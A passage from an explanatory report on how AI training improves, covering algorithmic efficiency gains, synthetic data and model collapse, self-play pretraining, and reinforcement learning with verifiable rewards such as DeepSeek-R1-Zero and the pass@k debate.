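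A small experiment can easily miss changes like these. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, moving from the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule brings almost no benefit at 10^19 FLOP, the largest budget in the September 2026 experiment. The gain grows to about 3.4 times at 10^22 FLOP and 7 times at 10^23. A developer who tested the Chinchilla rule only at 10^19 FLOP would have seen no reason to adopt it. Conversely, Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

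The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two changes remained dominant in all the team's sensitivity tests, so their dominance is more certain than the total.

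Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data or include it in their total, so their result is compatible with the September 2026 experiment. The two studies suggest that a change of architecture brought the largest gain before 2019 and that better text has mattered more since, at least in small models. Epoch AI's review adds that capabilities kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little. Better data can explain that more easily than a method whose benefit grows with compute.

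A method whose advantage grows with compute can also look like a change in the pace of progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the efficiency advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grew by about 63 per cent a year as compute budgets rose, without any further invention. The same models showed no growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

### The largest single steps

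The largest gains on record look very different depending on whether one asks about general ability or a particular skill.

| Innovation | Compute-efficiency gain | Measured on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.2 times (3.3 to 45.7) | Predicting text | Ho and colleagues |
| Transformer | 61 times | English-to-French translation | Hernandez and Brown, cited by Ho and colleagues |
| Chinchilla rule | 2 to 4 times | Predicting text, at the scale of leading models | Ho and colleagues |
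| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 times | Some mathematics and common-sense tests | Davidson and colleagues |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 times; over 67 times | Science tests; mathematics tests | Davidson and colleagues |
| InstructGPT's training on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 times; none | Following instructions; many other language tests | Davidson and colleagues |
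| Early reasoning models | About 10 times | Science and mathematics tests | Epoch AI |

Davidson and colleagues studied improvements that developers make to models after pretraining. On the relevant tests, most helped as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 5, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original run, though some techniques made the model a hundred times more expensive to use. The researchers took their figures from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single one. Many of these figures are minimums, because the improved model beat the largest unimproved model available for comparison.

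The InstructGPT figure shows how large the measure can get when pretraining hardly teaches a skill. A model that has learned only to continue text may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Making the model larger does little to fix this, so it would take an enormous amount of compute to match a small amount of the right training. The cleaned scientific text also helped far more in mathematics than in science generally. In both cases, a small amount of well-chosen data brought out a skill that the main training had left weak, and the gain was much smaller or absent on other tasks.

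The Transformer's gain was far more general. Ho and colleagues estimate it at 7.2 times, equal to nearly two years of progress at their average rate, and this may be too low if the advantage grows with compute. They also found that efficiency improved much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, while other cut-off years made little difference. The timing fits the Transformer, but they had few results from before 2017 and don't regard the pattern as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

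## Text written by machines as training data

The September 2026 comparison of old and new text did not include text written by language models, although developers now train on a lot of it. Developers can't run out of synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a machine, while they have the computing power to make more. It is less clear whether models can learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the available human text.

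### How developers make it

The simplest method is rephrasing, in which a developer has a language model rewrite a web page, perhaps as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a model to turn each page into a Wikipedia-style article. These articles averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, it can write many versions of the same page. Rephrasing adds few facts and can introduce mistakes, but training on several wordings of a fact can help a model learn the fact rather than one particular sentence.

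A model can also write new text, such as a textbook chapter or a set of exercises, from a topic or a few facts. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) cites the *TinyStories* project, in which small models learned to write coherent English from stories that GPT models had written using a three-year-old's vocabulary. The model writing the text draws on its own training, so it can cover subjects missing from the developer's collection.

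Rule-generated sequences contain no human writing. A short program prints symbols according to fixed rules, such as a made-up grammar. The sequences carry no facts about the world, but they can contain patterns that also occur in language, such as repetition, nesting and links between distant symbols.

### Whether a model can learn from its own output

A common objection is that a model can't gain information by reading what it wrote. Information theory has an exact version of this, called the data processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, X the human text that records some of them, and Y the text that a model makes from X. Then:

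I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I(X; W) is the amount of information that X carries about W. Rewriting X can't increase it. If a page doesn't give the height of a mountain, a model working from that page alone can only guess it.

The inequality is a theorem, but it implies that synthetic text is useless for training only if the learner has already extracted everything in the human text, the model that wrote the synthetic text knows no more than the learner, and no outside information affects which text the developer keeps. Each of these assumptions can fail.

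Standard information theory ignores the computation needed to extract information. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, 89 and 97, so by that theory a note listing them adds no information. But the note is useful to a reader who can't do the calculation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training procedure take little space to write down, but the trained network contains megabytes of information about openings and tactics.

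They propose a measure of information for a learner with a limited computing budget. Among all the programs that can predict the data X within that budget, find the program P that minimises:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure that the learner can extract. The second term measures what still looks random. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one, and neither does a simple repeating pattern. For a neural network, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss.

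Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. With one rule, the models learned a simple pattern almost immediately. With another, they learned nothing, because they couldn't distinguish the result from random noise. With a third, their loss kept falling slowly as they found more structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, so computation can create something new for a model to learn but often doesn't. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure will be useful for a particular task.

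The second assumption fails when a weaker model is trained on text generated by a stronger one, because it can then acquire some of the stronger model's knowledge. This can help a developer catch up, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use. That developer can partly get around this by training a new model on text from an ensemble, as Kim and colleagues did.

Outside checks add information by selecting which text to keep. Suppose a model writes 1,024 solutions that seem equally likely to be right, and only one is. A checker that identifies the right one supplies 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,024) that the model didn't have. People do the same when they publish only a model's best answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks relies on automatic checks of this kind.

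### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models got worse over successive generations when most of each model's training data came from earlier models. They called this process model collapse.

Rare material is easily lost when models train on other models' output. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a model's output, a 1,000-word sample has about a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the word, and nor can later models trained only on its output. Variety also shrinks. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simple case in which researchers repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous one, until its width shrinks to zero. With 100 samples a round, the standard estimate of the variance is on average 1 per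 cent too low. The expected variance falls to 37 per cent of the original after 100 rounds and below 1 per cent after 500.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When the researchers kept the real data and added each model generation's output to it, the models no longer collapsed.

A simplified calculation shows why keeping old data limits the build-up of errors. Suppose each generation produces the same amount of data and adds a random error with a variance of 1 to an estimate. If new data replaces the old, the errors add up, and the variance after ten generations is 10. If developers keep all the data, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the second generation's error has half its original effect, the third's has a third, and so on. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which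 never exceeds 1.65.

Researchers still disagree about whether keeping the old data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one study in which collapse persisted when real and synthetic data were mixed, and another that argued accumulating data only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

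The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues meant an error that grows without limit. Keeping the old data prevents that in the calculation above, but the variance still ends up nearly 65 per cent higher than after the first generation. Someone who defines collapse as any lasting loss compared with real data would call that collapse.

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* reports that a single data point from the outside world may be enough to prevent model collapse. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) adds that building in prior knowledge can have the same effect. The result is probably less reassuring than it sounds, because preventing a complete breakdown is much easier than preserving everything a model has learned, and one data point can't restore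 thousands of lost facts.

Developers can avoid the worst case by keeping their archives of human text. A more realistic problem is that new web pages increasingly contain unlabelled machine-written text. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) proposes choosing training text by how poorly the model predicts it, so developers don't need to know whether a person or a machine wrote it. In the paper's experiments, this worked at least as well as training on human text.

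### What rephrasing has achieved

Maini and colleagues introduced large-scale rephrasing in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They found that a rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters gave most of the benefit of one with 7 billion, according to a summary in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). In *BeyondWeb* (2025), which tested rephrasing at the scale of a trillion tokens, rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters brought little further gain. A rewriter's own test scores were also a poor guide to the value of its text. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from presenting the material in a new form, because otherwise a more knowledgeable rewriter should help more.

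Roberts and colleagues fitted a scaling law that includes the share of rephrased text:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R is the share of training tokens that are rephrased, and T is the number of distinct human tokens available. The irreducible loss, E, now varies with R, because E depends on how closely the training mixture resembles the test text. F is a penalty for repeating human text, based on the one Lovelace and colleagues developed.

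They also counted the cost of rewriting, which earlier studies of the best share had ignored. A rewriter with N_r parameters uses about 2N_r operations to read each token and another 2N_r to write one, so the total compute is:

C = 6ND + 4N_r·R·D

Rephrasing text becomes a better use of compute as the model being trained on it gets larger. With a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters, rewriting a token takes about 11 times as much compute as training a 100-million-parameter model on it, but only about 5 per cent as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it.

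The researchers fitted their law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and used it to predict that the best share at 10^22 FLOP would be 32 per cent. They then trained models with 22 billion parameters on four different shares, and the model with 32 per cent did best. The rewriter was SmolLM2-1.7B, an openly released model trained with about ten times as much compute as each of the new models. The table gives bits per byte, a form of loss measured per byte of text, where lower is better.

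| Test text | Trained on human text only | Trained on 32% rephrased text | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| C4 web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The new model beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, so a rewriter's ability does not strictly limit the model trained on its text. But rephrasing helped little with ordinary prose, lowering the loss by about 1 per cent on Wikipedia and not at all on C4. A third of the average improvement came from programming languages. The rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on large collections of code, which the human text in this experiment mostly lacked. The new model seems to have learned some of what SmolLM2 knew from the rewritten pages, and its gain on programming languages came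 largely from this better coverage.

A second experiment is closer to the situation of a leading developer, which has limited text and no stronger model to use. Roberts and colleagues started with 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass through that text, then used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow rewriting instructions. The rewriter then rewrote the whole collection. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a model trained on a mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best model trained only on repeated human text. But on question-answering tests, the 3-billion-parameter model did better without rewritten text until the training budget exceeded the equivalent of six passes through the human text.

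The improvement is hard to explain by knowledge from the stronger model, since that model's examples came to only 7 million tokens. It is the clearest evidence here that a model can benefit from text written by a model of its own size, even without an outside check on each page.

The best share of synthetic text in training data varies a lot between studies. Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), using a 7-billion-parameter model to write the synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tested synthetic text in training runs of about a trillion tokens.

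| Study | Size of the trained model | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | About 30% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | About 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | About 25% |
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful human text | 22 billion | 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues, scarce human text, budget of 3 epochs | 3 billion | 13% |
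| Roberts and colleagues, scarce human text, budget of 24 epochs | 3 billion | 71% |

The best share of synthetic text tends to rise with model size and compute, and with how often the developer would otherwise have to repeat human text. Roberts and colleagues put it below 10 per cent in the smallest runs with plentiful human text. That may help explain why Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, found that models did worse in pretraining as the synthetic share rose. Kang and colleagues likewise found that rephrased text alone was worse than human text.

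It isn't clear how far these gains will extend. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which discounts each paraphrased token, projected that paraphrasing would stop helping models above 7 billion parameters. The 22-billion-parameter result contradicts that, although its rewriter added knowledge of code that the human text lacked. In a 2025 experiment described by Roberts and colleagues, a 123-billion-parameter model wrote mathematical text for much smaller models, and the benefit levelled off at about 300 billion tokens. Rephrasing also helped less when Roberts and colleagues started with DataComp-LM's filtered collection, so developers who already have very good text may have less to gain.

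### Training on sequences with no human content

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained two networks together, both starting from random parameters. A generator wrote short computer programs, and a learner tried to predict the bytes those programs printed. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs that would push the learner's parameters further in the direction they had recently been moving. The idea is that learning from real patterns builds up over time, while the effects of noise cancel out. Rewarding difficulty alone would have favored random bytes, which are impossible to predict but teach nothing.

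The generator soon wrote programs that printed Fibonacci numbers and powers of three, while 164 million randomly written programs produced neither. As training compute grew, the learner also became better at predicting English text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on. For text, the part of the loss that more training could remove fell by about 25 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. Published exponents for models trained on human text imply a fall of 10 to 20 per cent.

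That comparison flatters the method, because facts put a floor under the loss. Cowsik and colleagues suggest splitting the data term in the Chinchilla formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of information about the particular world that produced the text, such as names, dates and the meanings of words. D_u is the amount of structure that many kinds of data share. Self-play can increase D_u as long as compute is available, but it doesn't change D_c. This split offers an explanation for the results, but the researchers haven't tested it directly. According to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), they stressed that the method can't teach a model facts about the real world.

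Self-play also helped the network learn faster from real data. After self-play, it needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million for a network starting from random parameters. It learned faster from text and images too, but its advantage had narrowed considerably by the end of training. The comparison didn't count the self-play itself, which involved up to 34 billion tokens, about 200 times the number saved on audio. One round of self-play can serve many later models, so this need not rule it out. But the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and a simpler baseline, sequences from made-up grammars, worked better for text and code.

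Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a larger model, with about 300 million parameters, on 150 billion tokens. A different small random network generated each training sequence, so the model could do well only by working out the rules of each new sequence as it went along.

They then gave it up to a million bytes of Wikipedia in each of six languages, without changing its parameters. With no context, it needed about 8 bits to predict each byte, which is no better than guessing. By the end, it needed 0.9 to 2.4, depending on the language. It also learned to count from examples and to judge which of two numbers was larger. On program code, it needed about 15 per cent fewer bits than PPMd, a conventional compression method. It still predicted text worse than ordinary language models did, and predicting which bytes tend to follow others doesn't require knowing what the words mean. Both this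 team and Cowsik's used human text to choose some settings, but not for training.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models first on piano music, protein sequences, cellular automata or made-up grammars, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text. With the best of these first stages, a model needed only about 60 per cent as many tokens, including those from the first stage, to match the loss of a model trained only on language.

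The lower loss didn't consistently raise scores on language tests, where the differences were about one percentage point. Even random numbers lowered the loss slightly, so part of the effect may have little to do with learning useful structure. Training first on English Wikipedia worked much better than any alternative, so rule-generated data is a poor substitute for more text when more text is available.

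### Delaying a shortage or causing a jump

Rephrasing looks more like a way to delay a shortage of human text than a cause of sudden gains. Training sets are growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, so replacing 32 per cent of the human tokens in a training run with rephrased ones would delay the shortage by about five months. Replacing 71 per cent would delay it by about 17 months, if that share worked as well for very large models as it did for one with 3 billion parameters. Rephrasing may also lower the irreducible loss a little, but a developer gets that benefit only once, and many developers already use the method.

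Text from a stronger model can produce a level jump in a skill that a developer's own data barely covers. When Roberts and colleagues replaced all the human text in a 10^22 FLOP run with rewritten text, the loss on programming tests fell from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. Such a jump could move a weaker developer forward quickly, but it wouldn't raise the best score in the field, because another model already had the skill. For the leading developer, text composed by a model seems more likely to bring a jump when an outside check can pick out work better than that model's usual output.

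Rule-generated data is the most speculative option and the hardest to rule out. Its supply has no obvious limit, and if a lack of general structure is limiting the largest models, self-play could remove that limit faster than more web pages would. The small experiments give little reason to expect this, because the early advantage from rule-generated data shrank as training on real data continued. A model trained on trillions of tokens has also probably already learned most of the simple patterns that short programs can produce. Much stronger evidence would be a model with billions of parameters that, after rule-generated data and full training on text, still did better on reasoning tests than a model trained only on text with the same total compute.

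## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts problems, a program tests the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers often call it RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It produced the reasoning models that began appearing in September 2024, so it is the best recent test of whether a new training method can cause a sudden gain.

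### From eight answers to one update

Suppose a developer has the model try eight times to solve a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model picks its words partly at random, so the solutions differ. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25.

The training software then works out how each answer did compared with the group. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is:

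score = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these scores. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The slightly altered model then attempts the next problems.

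| Right answers out of eight | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A right answer counts most when right answers are rare. But if every attempt at a problem is wrong, all the attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this makes the hardest problems useless for training, although they could teach the model most. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain no right answer 85 per cent of the time. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

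Every token in an answer gets the same score, so training also rewards the faulty steps in a solution that reaches the right number by luck.

This way of scoring comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which called it group relative policy optimisation. The usual method before it, PPO, trained an extra network to estimate how well the model should be doing. Comparing answers with one another removes the need to keep that network in memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

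### What the training did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek ran an unusually clean test of the method in January 2025. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. They rewarded only correct answers and use of a required format. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

In each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the share of questions it answered correctly on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The share reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question.

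The model's answers also grew much longer during training. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. Performance jumped at step 8,200, but this was because the researchers had doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens.

This training took little computing power compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts it at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. With about 4 per cent more compute, the method multiplied a competition score by five, which is about as close to a sudden gain as a single skill can get.

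### How long the breakthrough took

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had been in development for years when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The model was ahead of the earlier trend, and to people outside the laboratories the breakthrough seemed to arrive with its release.

DeepMind's AlphaZero used self-play in 2017, with the rules of chess, shogi or Go determining the winner. Self-play avoids groups in which every attempt fails, because a beginner playing another beginner still wins about half the decisive games. A language model, however, may fail every attempt at a hard mathematics problem.

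STaR, a method published in 2022, applied a simpler version of the idea to language models. The researchers had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. In the example above, STaR would keep the two correct solutions and discard the other six. When the model failed a question, the researchers told it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

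In November 2023, news reports described an OpenAI prototype that could solve simple mathematics problems. *DeepSeekMath* appeared in February 2024. The first public product, o1-preview, followed in September, about ten months after the reports of the prototype, and DeepSeek openly released its models in January 2025. People inside OpenAI would have seen a series of improving experiments, while everyone else saw their combined effect in one release. The jump on a chart of released models therefore shows when OpenAI published its work, which is a poor guide to how quickly the company made the discovery.

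Progress in pretraining probably helped determine the timing. DeepSeek's base model already got 15.6 per cent of its AIME attempts right, or about 2.5 in every 16, so there were plenty of correct answers to reinforce. A much weaker model would have produced mostly groups with no correct answers on problems this hard. Steady improvement in pretraining could therefore have made an old idea suddenly useful.

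### The case that it only brings out existing ability

How much further reinforcement learning can go depends on whether it creates new ability or only makes a model use what it learned in pretraining more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

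Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent, and its pass@256 is nearly 100 per cent, because it will almost certainly solve both problems given 256 attempts at each. After training, it solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50 per cent.

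Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. The trained model's solutions were also quite likely outputs of the base model, though this check covered only two problems. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts.

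A model can pass this test by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposed counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right, and concluded that the training does promote correct reasoning. But guessing can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found. They read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test case.

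Short training was a more serious limitation, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a longer run could overtake the base model. Khatri and colleagues describe a later attempt, ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The trained model reportedly found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

### Training at the edge of ability

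Commercial models are trained on so much text that outsiders can rarely tell whether a skill is new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by making all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning on easier or harder problems. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

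On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but never raised pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, pass@128 rose clearly when the models trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved. This training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. These results may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning produces new abilities. The studies that found no new ability used ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while those that found it used artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

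*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how new ability could come from improving old skills. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem only 0.24 per cent of the time. If training raises the success rate per step to 70 per cent, that figure rises to 17 per cent. The researchers trained models only on single operations in four made-up algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates for the separate steps. Some skills got worse, because the training rewards the average result and doesn't protect each skill.

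Part of this disagreement is about how to define an ability. Wang and colleagues say a model lacks an ability if it almost never succeeds in 128 attempts. But a model with a 0.24 per cent success rate would have about a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, a number within the range Yue and colleagues consider realistic. A model that goes from 0.24 to 17 per cent becomes much more useful, whether or not anyone calls that a new ability. The gain can look sudden even if accuracy on each step rises smoothly, as with long answers that need every token right.

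### What the 2026 experiments add

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show in *Select and Improve* what the training can miss. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic in which unfamiliar symbols stood for the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind of problem, and working backwards suits the second.

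Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and a third on both, with the method for each problem chosen at random. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward-only version at about 50 per cent. The version trained on both learned which method to use on which problem and exceeded 95 per cent. Neither of the others learned the missing method, but their reinforcement learning used only 1,024 problems, with eight answers per group, and a much larger effort might have found it.

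Studies of how models combine skills don't fit together neatly:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found strong gains on each, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the problem called for a new strategy.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models went on to solve puzzles with more numbers, using arrangements of operations they had not met in training.
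- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared practice on separate skills with practice on combined tasks, and found separate practice insufficient for learning to combine them.

Repeating a familiar kind of step seems easier for models than combining different kinds of skills, which would also explain why Wang and colleagues got good results from single-step practice.

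A small amount of outside help can get a model past problems it always fails. Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every problem, then picked 20 problems that it could barely solve or just missed. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions before returning to reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) ended up an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. Training on 20 well-chosen examples a round can therefore give a model more problems to practise on, but the new ideas came from the teacher.

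Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. Single-attempt accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. They inserted mistakes into worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well throughout, so the model's representation of mistakes apparently did not change. Pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, contrary to what Yue and colleagues had found, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 128. The first measurement came after 200 training steps, so the study would have missed any earlier change.

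Theoretical work also supports a limited role for the method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already produces enough of the desired answers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a current consensus, similar to the view of Zhang and colleagues, that the training mainly sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

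If that is right, reinforcement learning can bring a large one-off gain when developers first apply it to a strong base model, because pretraining has left the model with many skills it uses unreliably. Further gains then depend on bringing harder problems within the model's reach. Better pretraining can do that, and so can reinforcement learning itself, since a model that improves on easier problems can start to solve harder ones. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how far repeated reinforcement learning can improve the largest ones.

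### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how gains from reinforcement learning grow with compute. They found an S-shaped curve, unlike the gradually flattening curves of pretraining:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. The table uses B = 2, close to the value they fitted to their best recipe.

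| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 1% |
| One third | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 90% |
| 10 times | 99% |

Increasing compute ninefold therefore takes the model from 10 to 90 per cent of the possible gain, and another ninefold increase adds very little. If a developer went through the steep part of the curve between two releases, the public would see a jump, but someone watching the training run could have predicted it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and correctly forecast performance over the next 50,000.

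The ceiling for that model was a success rate of about 61 per cent on mathematics problems held back from training. Many changes to the method affected only how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few raised it. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Allowing longer answers also helped. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

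The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so progress can continue after one curve levels off. A developer who keeps adding harder problems and larger models moves from one S-shaped curve to the next. If this happens often enough, overall progress can look like steady growth.

### Why GPT-5 may have needed less compute than GPT-4.5

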